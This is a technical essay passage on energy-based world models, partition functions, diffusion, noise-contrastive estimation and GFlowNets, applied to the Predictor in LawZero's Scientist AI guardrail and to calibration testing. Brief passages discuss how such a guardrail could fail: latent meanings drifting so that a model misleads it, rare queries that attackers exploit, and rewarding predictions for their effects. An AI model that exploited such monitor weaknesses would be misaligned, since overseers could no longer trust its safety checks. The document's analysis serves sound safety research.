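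*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) works around the problem by finding the clusters, fitting a separate model to each, and weighting each model by the number of examples in its cluster. Zhang and colleagues instead mix the data with a broad bell curve that fills the space between clusters, train on the mixture, and subtract the bell curve afterwards. On four clusters with shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model from 3.52 to 0.17. However, the subtraction requires Z. They could compute Z by numerical integration because their examples had two dimensions, but numerical integration is impossible for a video.

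### Training at many noise levels

Adding noise to the data also fills the gap, and it leaves the share of each cluster unchanged. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 10 makes the two clusters overlap. The gradients for the 50/50 and 90/10 splits then differ by up to 0.1, about the typical size of the gradient, and many noisy values fall where the difference is large. Diffusion models train on a range of noise levels, so they can learn the shares from the higher levels.

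In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) prove that for two bell-curve clusters in any number of dimensions, a small training error across noise levels implies a small error in each cluster's share. They also tested a mixture of handwritten digits, 40% ones and 60% eights. With a standard sequence of noise levels, the share of ones among the generated digits was within 1% of the correct value in relative terms. When they altered the sequence so that the training loss depended ten times less on the shares, the relative error rose to 31%, which would turn a share of 40% into about 28% or 52%. The digits looked equally good, so inspecting individual samples would not reveal the error.

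The farther apart the clusters are, the stronger the noise has to be. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, for a mixture of two linear relationships, the training signal for their shares disappears at any fixed noise level as the relationships move apart.

The energies of clean data can be wrong even when the samples have the right proportions, because a diffusion sampler follows gradients from strong noise to weak noise and never uses the energy of the finished sample. In *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) therefore add a classification task called DiffCLF. The model must identify the noise level of a noisy example, using probabilities computed from the energies it assigns to that example at several levels. The correct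 probabilities depend on the clusters' shares. OuYang and colleagues prove that score matching and DiffCLF together have a single best solution, the true distribution at every noise level.

OuYang and colleagues compared training methods on mixtures of 40 clusters. In 32 dimensions, models trained with and without the classification task produced samples of the same quality, both scoring 1.20, but the classification loss was 4.04 with the task and 85.07 without it. A third model, which learned how energy changes with the noise level, as in the work of Guth and colleagues on photographs, scored 6.13 and produced much worse samples. Classification loss favors DiffCLF, which trains on it directly. But in another test, on 128-dimensional data, they compared the learned energies with exact values, and only DiffCLF's agreed closely throughout.

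The closest test to a yes-or-no question comes from chemistry. OuYang and colleagues estimated the difference in free energy between a small molecule in water and the same molecule in a vacuum. The reference value was 29.43. An existing method gave 27.30, and adding DiffCLF gave 29.02. Errors of the same size in a world model's log-odds would make the odds wrong by a factor of 8.4 with the existing method and 1.5 with DiffCLF added. The smaller error could still turn a probability of 50% into 60%. OuYang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small, and they leave images and text to future work.

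### Short sampling runs

Maximum likelihood training is sensitive to each separate cluster's share of the probability, but it requires samples from the model. Each step lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples from the current model, and the two changes cancel when the samples match the data. Drawing proper samples at every step takes too long, so researchers have often used short Markov chains that stop before reaching equilibrium.

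Suppose 90% of the data are in the left cluster and 10% in the right, half of the chains start in each, and none runs long enough to cross. The samples are then split 50/50 whatever the energies are. Because the left cluster has too few samples, training keeps lowering its energy, and the energy gap between the clusters can grow far beyond the correct 2.2. If the chains start from real examples instead, as in contrastive divergence, the samples are already split 90/10, and training leaves the gap at its initial value.

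*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp et al., 2019) examines this problem for images. It reports that short runs easily produce realistic pictures, but that much longer runs with the energy functions from all previous implementations produce oversaturated images with far lower energies than real photographs. Those energy functions therefore gave the highest weights to pictures unlike anything in the data. Nijkamp and colleagues obtained realistic images from long runs by using 500 steps per update instead of 100 and continuing old chains instead of restarting them from noise.

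A companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), instead treats the short run itself as the image generator and discards the energy function. That is reasonable for making pictures, but a Scientist AI can't do this because it computes log-odds from energies. Later methods made sampling easier by moving between neighboring noise levels. OuYang and colleagues note that these methods still depend on compute-heavy sampling loops, which DiffCLF doesn't need.

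### Prediction error as an energy

To handle unpredictable detail in video, LeCun proposes predicting an abstract representation, which gives a different kind of energy. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder converts frames into lists of numbers, and a predictor uses the representation of one part of a video to predict that of another. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) defines the energy as the error of this prediction. An encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same representation, so the training includes penalties that keep the representations varied. This training does not ensure that the exponential of minus the energy is proportional to a probability.

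With the right scaling, squared error would be a suitable energy if prediction errors followed a bell curve with the same spread in every scene. But a flickering crowd is harder to predict than an empty room, so an ordinary event in the crowd may have a larger error than an impossible event in the room.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a video model of this type, with a method from infant research. They showed it pairs of videos that were identical except that one contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The model passed if its prediction error, which researchers call surprise, was higher for the impossible video. Guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel,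 while models that predict pixels or text were close to chance. These are best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of preceding frames that worked best for each physical property.

Matched pairs are much easier to judge than single videos. The two videos in a pair have nearly the same background, lighting and motion, so most of the error they share cancels when we compare them. To judge a single video, we need one threshold that works for every scene. Suppose an impossible event always adds 0.3 to the error, but the error of ordinary videos varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing pairs gives the right answer every time, but if the variation follows a bell curve, the best single threshold is right only 56% of the time.

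Garrido and colleagues found that, for judging single videos, the highest surprise during the video works better than the average. With this measure, V-JEPA did at least as well as people on every property in IntPhys's private test set. A later experiment, reported in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026), was much less favorable. It tested V-JEPA 2 on simulated videos of a ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform, which is possible only when the platform is there, or kept falling, which is possible only through the opening.

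The error was higher on average when the ball stopped, both over the opening and over the platform. Over the opening, where stopping is impossible, the impossible video correctly had the higher error. Over the platform, the possible video, in which the ball landed, had a higher error than the one in which it passed through. Hristov and colleagues set a threshold using 24 scenes and tested it on 256 others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on possible and impossible videos, was 80.7% over openings, 27.1% over platforms and 53.9% overall. It flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform.

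The error also changed with features unrelated to physics. In videos from another benchmark, shifting the colors throughout a clip lowered the error, and replacing the clip with a single repeated frame usually raised it. The representations contain some of the missing information. On IntPhys 2, a harder successor to IntPhys, a simple classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's representations distinguished possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy.

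The platform example shows that the order can be wrong even within a matched pair, and other tests suggest the same. *IntPhys 2* (2025) found that V-JEPA's surprise rose when a ball entered the frame and sped up, but when the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which adds physical measurements to training, reached 57.8% on pairs from GRASP, 2.2 points above a comparable model without them.

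The error can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) separately measured the error in the part of the picture where the impossible event becomes visible. They tested a V-JEPA model partway through training on head-camera videos of young children. The error over the whole picture gave the right answer for 66 of 150 pairs, but in 19 of those 66, the error at the event gave the wrong one. By the end of training, the local and overall answers agreed on about 89% of pairs, including pairs where both were wrong.

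A yes-or-no query resembles a matched pair, since both answers have the same context. But the pair tests check only which energy is higher. The probability also depends on the size of the difference between the two energies, and these benchmarks can't test whether that size is right because every pair contains exactly one impossible video.

### Finding and repairing a wrong gap

A sampled probability can be wrong because of the energies or because of the sampler. Starting chains from both answers, the usual check on a sampler, helps to tell which. If the chains from both sides agree after many crossings, any remaining difference between their estimate and the event's frequency in held-out data suggests that the energies are wrong. A correct estimate doesn't by itself show that the energies are right. In the two-cluster example, chains started from real examples split 90/10 give the correct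 10% only because they almost never cross between clusters, and they would give the same figure if the energy function weighted the clusters equally.

Suppose such chains give rain a probability of 10%, but it rained on 270 of 1,000 nights kept out of training. The log-odds of rain should be about −0.99 instead of −2.20, so we can subtract 1.2 from the energy of every rainy world. This corrects the average probability of rain, like weighting clusters by their number of examples. It doesn't help much if the energies make rain too unlikely in winter and too likely in summer, so we also have to compare frequencies within different kinds of context. For events that never occurred in the held-out data, the comparison gives only an upper limit on their probability.

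A temperature correction multiplies every log-odds by the same positive number, which we choose to fit held-out outcomes. If training has only doubled all the log-odds, so that 70% appears as 84% and 90% as 99%, halving them restores the original probabilities exactly. But a temperature correction cannot move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. If a model wrongly gives two clusters equal weight, the log-odds are zero at every temperature.

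Changing the inverse temperature β of the energy function for whole worlds is different from scaling the log-odds of the answer, because β changes every world's weight before we add the weights up. In the earlier example, the dry world's energy was 10 lower than that of each of 2^20 rainy worlds, and the probability of rain was 98%. Doubling the log-odds would raise this to 99.96%, but doubling β lowers it to 0.2%. Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that changing the temperature, unlike adding noise, changes how much of the probability each separate cluster holds. For two clusters of equal width, halving β turns a 90/10 split into 75/25.

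Neither kind of temperature correction would fix V-JEPA 2's errors with the falling ball. The gap has the right sign over the opening and the wrong sign over the platform, and multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change its sign. A separate correction for each setting could work, but a program would first have to detect whether there was a platform under the ball.

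## Training a network to answer the question directly

A Markov chain that changes its answer slowly can need 147,000 steps to estimate one probability to within 0.05, and it has to start again for the next question. That is too slow for a guardrail that checks every action of a busy AI agent. With amortized inference, a network trained in advance answers each new question in a single pass. If training takes as much computation as 10 billion steps of the chain, the network uses less computation in total after about 68,000 questions.

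For the lawn, we could draw 1,000 mornings from the Gibbs distribution and train a network to predict rain from the state of the grass, using the logarithmic score. About 293 of the mornings have wet grass, and it rained before about 258 of those. The penalty for wet mornings is lowest if the network answers 258/293, or 88%, the probability we found by dividing by the partition function. The network learns the result of the sum from examples, and after training we no longer need the sampler.

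Most real contexts appear only once in training, so the network has to generalize from similar ones, and it may do badly on contexts unlike any it trained on. It also copies the sampler's mistakes, so if the chain never reached the rainy worlds, the network will learn that rain doesn't happen. The main training methods don't depend on a slow sampler, but each needs something else instead.

### Learning from resolved questions

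The simplest alternative to sampling worlds is to train on answers from the real world. An answer head is a small set of output layers on top of a larger network. It takes a context and a proposition and produces one number, the log-odds of yes. We train it on questions whose answers are known, with the logarithmic or Brier score as the penalty. Because both scores are strictly proper, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability of yes equals the actual frequency of yes among questions that the network can't tell apart. The method normalizes only over the two answers, so it needs neither Z nor an energy function.

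Training the head requires labels, and the labeled questions can differ from the ones we care about. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of action causes harm. Investigators establish the outcome for 80% of the harmful actions, because damage prompts an inquiry, but for only 20% of the harmless ones. Harmful actions then make up 31% of the labeled cases, and a perfectly trained head will output 31%. If we know the two rates, we can subtract log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, from the log-odds and recover the 10%.

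No such correction is possible for some of the questions a Scientist AI has to answer, such as questions about a catastrophe that has never happened, or questions about people's hidden motives, which may never be resolved.

### Telling real configurations from noise

Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, creates its own labels. Like other contrastive learning methods, it trains a classifier to tell real configurations from artificial ones, but it also learns the unknown normalizing constant as a parameter.

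Let E be the energy function and k a trainable number, so that the model's log-probability for a configuration c is −E(c) − k. Mix equal numbers of real configurations, which have distribution p, and noise configurations from a distribution q whose probabilities we can compute. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that c is real are log p(c) − log q(c). Putting the model in place of p gives the classifier

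log-odds that c is real = −E(c) − k − log q(c)

We train E and k together with the logarithmic score. With enough data and a flexible enough energy function, the best classifier has −E(c) − k = log p(c) for every c. Taking exponentials and summing over all configurations gives Z exp(−k) = 1, so k = log Z.

In ordinary maximum likelihood, k can't be a free parameter, because lowering it makes every real example look more probable, without limit. Here, lowering k also makes the classifier label noise as real data, which raises the penalty.

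We can check the formula on the lawn example, with noise that picks each of the four configurations equally often. Rain with wet grass makes up 25.8% of real mornings and 25% of the noise, so the log-odds that such a morning is real are 0.0325. Its energy is 1 and −log q is 1.386. Solving −1 − k + 1.386 = 0.0325 gives k = 0.354, and exp(0.354) is 1.424, which matches the partition function we computed before.

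The method fails when the noise looks nothing like the data. In the earlier example, each of 784 independent pixels is on with probability 0.9 in real images and 0.5 in the noise. Real images have about 706 pixels on, give or take 8, and noise images about 392, give or take 14. The correct classifier's log-odds are therefore extreme, typically +289 for real images and −401 for noise. If k is too high by 100, which makes Z wrong by a factor of 10^43, the log-odds become +189 and −501. The classifier still labels practically every image correctly, with a typical penalty below 10^−80, so training barely corrects k. Reducing the error in log Z to 1 would take at least 10^38 images of each kind.

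*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) deals with this by placing a series of distributions between the noise and the data and training a classifier on each neighboring pair. Each classifier estimates the log density ratio for its pair, and these add up to the log ratio between the noise and the data. Annealed importance sampling and DiffCLF use the same idea.

In a question-answering system, every context has its own partition function, so the constant k has to become a network k(x, y) that takes the context and the answer as inputs. The log-odds of yes are then k(x, yes) − k(x, no). But to train this network we need examples of worlds in which each answer holds, so we are short of labels again.

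### Sampling in proportion to a weight

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, can learn from the weights alone. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021. The network builds a configuration in steps and is trained to finish at each configuration with probability equal to that configuration's weight divided by Z.

It helps to picture water flowing through pipes. An amount Z leaves the starting point and divides at every step, and each finished configuration should receive an amount equal to its weight. The forward probabilities F determine how the water divides. If several routes lead to the same configuration, backward probabilities B determine how much of its weight arrives by each one. We can compute the flow along a route from either end, and the two results have to agree:

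Z × (product of the forward probabilities) = weight × (product of the backward probabilities)

Malkin and colleagues (2022) call this condition trajectory balance. It is sufficient because summing both sides over all the routes to one configuration gives Z × probability = weight, since the forward products sum to the probability of finishing there and the backward products sum to one. Summing this equation over all configurations shows that Z is the total weight. In training, log Z is learned, like k in noise-contrastive estimation, and the loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

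Suppose there are two possible causal links, from rain to wet grass (a) and from the sprinkler to wet grass (b). The weights are 1 for neither link, 2 for a alone, 3 for b alone and 4 for both, so Z is 10. The network starts with no links, and can add one or stop. It can add the two links in either order, so each order gets half the weight assigned to having both.

| Route | Forward probabilities | Z × forward product | Weight × backward product |
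|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a, stop | 0.4 × 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Add b, stop | 0.5 × 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Add a, then b | 0.4 × 0.5 | 2 | 4 × 0.5 |
| Add b, then a | 0.5 × 0.4 | 2 | 4 × 0.5 |

The network finishes with both links 40% of the time, which is the correct proportion. Without the backward probabilities, each of the two routes would get the full weight of 4, and the probability of "both" would rise to 8/14, or 57%.

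When only one route leads to each configuration, the backward probabilities are all 1. Z is then the configuration's weight divided by the product of the conditional probabilities along its route. We used this identity to recover Z from a few yes-or-no answers in the example with eight worlds. Trajectory balance turns it into a loss that compares the estimates of Z from different configurations.

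The comparison only covers routes tried during training. Suppose the network never adds link b. It can then stop immediately with probability 1/3, add a with probability 2/3, and set Z to 3. Both routes satisfy the condition exactly, so the loss is zero, but Z leaves out 70% of the weight and is too small by a factor of more than three. Markov chains have the same problem. One advantage of GFlowNets is that we can also train on routes from random exploration or known examples, because the condition must hold on every route.

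A trained GFlowNet can answer a yes-or-no question in two ways. It can draw independent worlds, each in a fixed number of steps, and we can count the fraction where the answer is yes. Alternatively, we can train it to learn log Z separately for the yes worlds and the no worlds, then subtract to get the log odds of yes. An error of 1 in that difference can change a probability of 50% to 73%. Of the three methods, training a GFlowNet best suits a world model that provides only energies, because it doesn't require resolved questions or real configurations. However, any errors in those energies carry over to its answers.

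### The total over all theories

A Bayesian world model needs the same kind of sum, whether or not its designers describe it in terms of energies. Suppose it rained on 14 of the last 20 nights. One theory, 10 bits long, gives rain a 50% chance every night, and another, 14 bits long, gives it 70%. If the prior halves with every bit, minus the logarithm of prior times likelihood is

energy of a theory = (length in bits) × log 2 − log(likelihood)

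This comes to 20.8 for the shorter theory and 21.9 for the longer one. If these were the only theories, they would have probabilities of 76% and 24%, and the chance of rain tonight would be 55%. After 200 nights with the same proportion of rain, the longer theory would be about 880,000 times as probable as the shorter one.

Computing the energy of one theory takes a single pass through the data, but there are too many theories to do this for all of them. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, and every string that states a theory has a weight. The number of possibilities grows quickly even if we ignore the details of each theory and count only causal graphs, which show which variables influence which, with arrows that never form a loop. Five variables allow 29,281 such graphs, and 20 variables allow about 2 × 10^72.

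In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to sample these graphs in proportion to prior times likelihood. It builds each graph one arrow at a time, skipping any arrow that would close a loop. The fraction of sampled graphs with an arrow from A to B is then its answer to the yes-or-no question of whether A directly influences B. For five variables, they could compute the exact answers by listing every graph, and the GFlowNet's answers were very close. They also tried it on 20 variables and on measurements of 11 proteins in human cells, where listing every graph is infeasible. They used families of theories whose likelihoods have exact formulas, which most interesting theories about the world lack.

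Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. A language model can easily compute the joint probability of a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. But computing how probable a line of reasoning is given the question and answer requires summing over all possible lines of reasoning. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to sample reasoning in proportion to the joint probability. Combining this with ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 64% to 75% on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with 10 labeled examples. With 50 examples, it made almost no difference.

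*FlowRL* (2025) used trajectory balance with a learned partition function to train models of up to 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, and reported an average accuracy about 10 points above a standard reinforcement learning method. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, with a closely related loss that replaces log Z with the average reward of several sampled answers. These results show that such squared losses work at very large scale. They are weaker evidence that the models learn the right probabilities, because the aim was to get more problems right, and a model can do that without sampling each solution in proportion to its weight.

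### What the Predictor's training has to achieve

The Predictor in the Scientist AI design is meant to give the posterior probability of a statement without sampling theories for every question. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is building the system.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. The squared difference between the Predictor's answer and the posterior, averaged over all queries, meets this requirement, but nobody can compute it because it contains the posterior. A usable loss must have the same minimum and be computable without knowing the posterior. Both the logarithmic score on sampled worlds and trajectory balance meet these conditions. Bengio and colleagues cite the work on causal graphs by Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation, but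 they state J only as a list of requirements, and there is no finished training algorithm for the Predictor.

J must be a weighted average of the losses on individual queries, with at least a minimum share of the weight on queries about harm. The size of that share matters. Suppose the loss is squared error and J has fallen to 0.0001. If queries about harm have 1% of the weight, the typical error on them could still be 10 percentage points, provided the other answers are perfect. With half the weight on those queries, their typical error could be at most 1.4 points.

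J also must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective into one part that fits explanations of past data and another that uses those explanations to train predictions about the future. A barrier in the training code prevents the second part from changing the explanations, so training can't favor a false account of the past for the convenient forecasts it produces.

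### Learning about facts that nobody labels

Most of the training data record what people said, so the Predictor has to learn about the facts behind those statements without direct data on them. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to treat the truth of X as a possible explanation whenever a record reports somebody claiming X. An unobserved quantity like the truth of X is called a latent variable.

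In the earlier diary example, the words "it rained" had a probability of 0.127. Rainy nights account for 0.12 of this, so given those words, the probability that it rained is 94%. A system trained on the records can adjust its estimates of rain and of the diarist's habits until they predict the records well.

But one diary isn't enough to answer the question. The words would appear just as often if it rained on 12.7% of nights and the diarist recorded every night correctly. Three diarists who make independent errors are generally enough, because the frequencies of the different combinations of entries determine both how often it rains and each diarist's habits. Even then, we need the meaning of the words to know which of the two kinds of night is the rainy one.

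Bengio and colleagues expect language to fix the meaning of a latent variable, because the same words name the fact and the claim, and one fact has to explain measurements, paraphrases and reports from many sources. They have not proved this and list it as an assumption to test. In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a listener asked which part of the program might be hard, and Bengio answered that this meaning might drift. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but can't rule it out, and suggests comparing the learned meanings with those of an ordinary language model. If "it is safe" came to mean "people would call it safe", the Predictor could fit its data well and still mislead a guardrail.

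### The Explainer

The Predictor can also answer a question in several steps, with help from a second trained model called the Explainer. The procedure combines the Explainer's suggestions with Monte Carlo averaging:

1. The Explainer proposes a few latent statements that bear on the question, and may arrange them in a chain or a causal graph.
2. The Predictor gives a probability for each statement, and the program uses these probabilities to draw a true-or-false value for each.
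3. The Predictor answers the original question with those values added to the context.
4. The program repeats this and averages the answers.

Suppose it rained heavily and we want to know whether a basement has flooded. The Explainer proposes the statement "the drain is blocked", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 10%. The Predictor gives flooding a probability of 80% if the drain is blocked and 2% if not, so the average is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8%. If we estimate this average from only ten draws, there is a 35% chance that the drain is clear in all of them, which would give an answer of 2%. With a single latent statement we could add up both cases exactly, but 20 statements have about a million combinations of true and false.

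If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, it wouldn't matter which statements the Explainer proposed, because averaging over any of them would give the same answer as asking directly. An Explainer that never proposed a blocked drain would do no harm, since the Predictor's direct answer would already allow for one. This is why Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for saving computation and not a source of truth. It helps only because a real Predictor makes errors, and only if the errors in the separate steps distort the final answer less than the error in the direct answer would. For example, if the Predictor wrongly gives the blocked drain a probability of 30%, the average rises to 25%.

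Tests on ordinary language models suggest that the averaged answer is not always more accurate than the direct one. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for probabilities directly, and for the pieces needed to calculate them as a weighted average. When the two results differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answers had the smaller average error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. There were only 16 to 32 such cases per model, and none of the models had the Predictor's training.

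### Next-token predictions from yes-or-no answers

Bengio and colleagues argue that a network that answers only yes-or-no questions is in principle no less capable than a language model that writes text, because one can recover next-token probabilities from the probabilities of true-or-false statements.

Suppose a record begins "the grass is". For each token in the vocabulary, there is a statement that the record continues with that token. Each statement is an "or" over every complete text that begins with "the grass is" followed by that token. Exactly one of the statements is true, so their posterior probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution.

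Asking about each token separately takes 50,000 queries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A real Predictor's answers also may not add up to exactly one, and if each is too high by 0.00001, the total is 1.5. A more efficient method is to number the tokens in binary and ask for one digit at a time, given the digits so far. This takes 16 queries per token, and the probabilities add up to one automatically, as in any locally normalized model.

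The construction shows that a Predictor that matched the posterior would contain everything needed to predict text, but not that training one is as easy as training a language model. Bengio and colleagues describe that as an engineering requirement and have not tested whether it can be met.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Bengio and colleagues prove an accuracy guarantee about confident errors, which they define using a number ρ. If ρ is 2%, the Predictor makes a confident error when it answers below 1% and the posterior is above 2%, or when it answers above 99% and the posterior is below 98%. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions the system receives, the share of those questions with confident errors shrinks toward zero as training continues.

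In every confident error at this level, the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than one percentage point. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, differences that large become rare, and so do confident errors. This short proof assumes convergence, which is the difficult part and remains unproved.

A unique minimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power makes training more likely to closely approach the single best solution. But training can stall before it gets there, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the posterior. The hardness theorems make both problems practical concerns.

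The Predictor can also converge on most questions while still getting unusual ones wrong. Suppose one question in a million is about a new kind of attack. The Predictor could get all of them wrong and still keep its overall rate of confident errors below one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries. People who want to get past a guardrail will look for those queries.

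The definition of a confident error also excludes some mistakes that affect the guardrail, which compares log-odds. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.1% and the Predictor answers 0.001%, the gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point, far too small to count as a confident error when ρ is 2%, but the gap in log-odds is 4.6. When measuring risk, Bengio and colleagues replace probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed limit, which keeps the log-odds finite. A limit of 0.01% shrinks this gap to 2.3, but the system can no longer distinguish between risks below the limit.

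A Predictor that answers 50% to every question never makes a confident error, but it isn't useful. Bengio describes the guarantee against such errors as one-sided, because we can trust the system when it is confident that something is true or false, but learn little when it answers "unknown". Future harm is seldom certain either way, so he proposes asking about its probability. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, even if the harm itself is a matter of chance.

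This makes it possible to build in a safety margin. If the Predictor is never more than one percentage point from the posterior, a guardrail that must block actions with a risk of 5% or more can allow only those for which the Predictor's answer is below 4%. It will then also block some acceptable actions. Choosing the margin requires knowing the size of the error, however, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

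### LawZero's experiments

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, that the work is under way and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. The main components are an estimator, which supplies probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses. The estimator starts from random parameters. Bengio and colleagues likewise don't plan to start the Predictor from a trained language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. But they suggest fine-tuning one with the new objective to see whether it becomes safer and more accurate.

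The public evidence for the Predictor is still mostly arguments. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental paper, on the separate question of whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Be Giant's November 10, 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other AI systems.

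## Testing calibration on questions whose answers are known

Once a system like the Predictor gives answers, a list of settled questions is enough to test its calibration:

1. Collect yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known but were not in the system's training data.
2. Record the probability of yes that the system gives for each question.
3. Group the questions by stated probability, for instance everything from 65% to 75%.
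4. In each group, compare the average stated probability with the fraction of questions whose answer was yes.
5. Average the Brier or logarithmic score over all the questions.

Suppose a system gives a probability of 70% to each of 1,000 claims, and 640 of them are true. If 70% were the right probability, we would expect about 700 to be true, with a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 14.5. The shortfall of 60 is about four standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. With only 100 claims, of which 64 are true, the gap is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

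This calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If the 1,000 claims are 50 groups of 20 that always come true or fail together, perhaps because each group depends on one election, the standard error rises to 65, and a shortfall of 60 is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

The test uses only stated probabilities and outcomes, not the partition function Z, so it works for any world model, including an energy-based one. But a failed test doesn't show whether the energies, the sampler or the trained network caused the error. The test also differs from the guarantee that Bengio and colleagues prove, which compares the Predictor with the Bayesian posterior rather than with actual outcomes.

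Researchers often summarize the results of step 4 with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts rarely have an ECE of zero, because outcomes vary by chance. For 1,000 such forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100% and sorted into ten groups, the expected ECE is about 0.03.

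A forecaster who always predicts the base rate, such as a 30% chance of rain every morning, can be detected with the Brier score but not with the ECE. This forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% on two days out of five and 10% on the others, and it rains on 60% and 10% of those days, respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has an average penalty of 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is the average squared distance between the second forecaster's probabilities and the base rate. The problem is more serious for a guardrail. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a system that answers 1% every time is calibrated, but it never blocks anything if the threshold for blocking is 5%.

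### Two answers or many

With two answers, a forecast is a single number, and rounding it to the nearest 10% leaves 11 possible forecasts. With ten answers, there are 92,378 ways to divide 100% among them in steps of 10%. Collecting 100 cases for each possible forecast takes 1,100 cases with two answers and more than 9 million with ten.

Full calibration requires that, among all the cases given the same list of probabilities, the answers occur with exactly those frequencies. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) call this distribution calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. The number of cases needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. Common substitutes check only the most probable answer, or each answer separately, but neither ensures that every user can accurately predict the losses from their decisions.

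Zhao and colleagues propose decision calibration. A user with a limited number of possible actions chooses the one that looks best given the forecasts. The forecasts pass if the average loss the user expects equals the average loss the user suffers, for every possible way of assigning losses to actions and answers. The number of cases this requires grows only polynomially with the numbers of answers and actions.

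In one test, a hospital used forecasts covering seven types of skin lesion to decide whether to treat. The actual losses were generally much larger than the forecasts implied, but almost matched them after recalibration. Recalibration also helped, though less, with 1,000 categories of photographs. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, even though it needs relatively few cases.

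Most of this difficulty disappears when a question has only two possible answers. A guardrail that can only allow or block an action makes its choice by comparing the probability of harm with a threshold, so we can check the forecasts on each side of the threshold separately. If 10,000 allowed actions have an average stated risk of 0.5%, about 50 of them should turn out harmful, give or take 7. To check every other threshold, we only need to sort the forecasts. A distribution over 10^473,000 video clips is too large to check in full, but we can test a probability of rain computed from it as easily as any other weather forecast.

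### From tokens to propositions

Most of the evidence about AI systems comes from language models, which normalize over the next token. A token's probability isn't the probability of a proposition. If a model can answer "Washington" or "George Washington", its probability for that answer is spread over several strings.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by listing the possible answers in the prompt and labeling them with letters, so each answer was a single token. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, small by current standards. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions and on true-or-false questions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse.

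For open-ended questions, the researchers had the model write an answer and then asked it for the probability that the answer was true. With examples in the prompt, these probabilities were well calibrated too. They also trained an answer head to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia, the head partly predicted which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions the model would get right, but its probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

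In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of all strings that give the same answer. This is the ratio formula with strings in place of worlds. They estimate the sums by drawing 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning, with the help of another language model for some tasks. They take the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and check how often that group's answer is correct.

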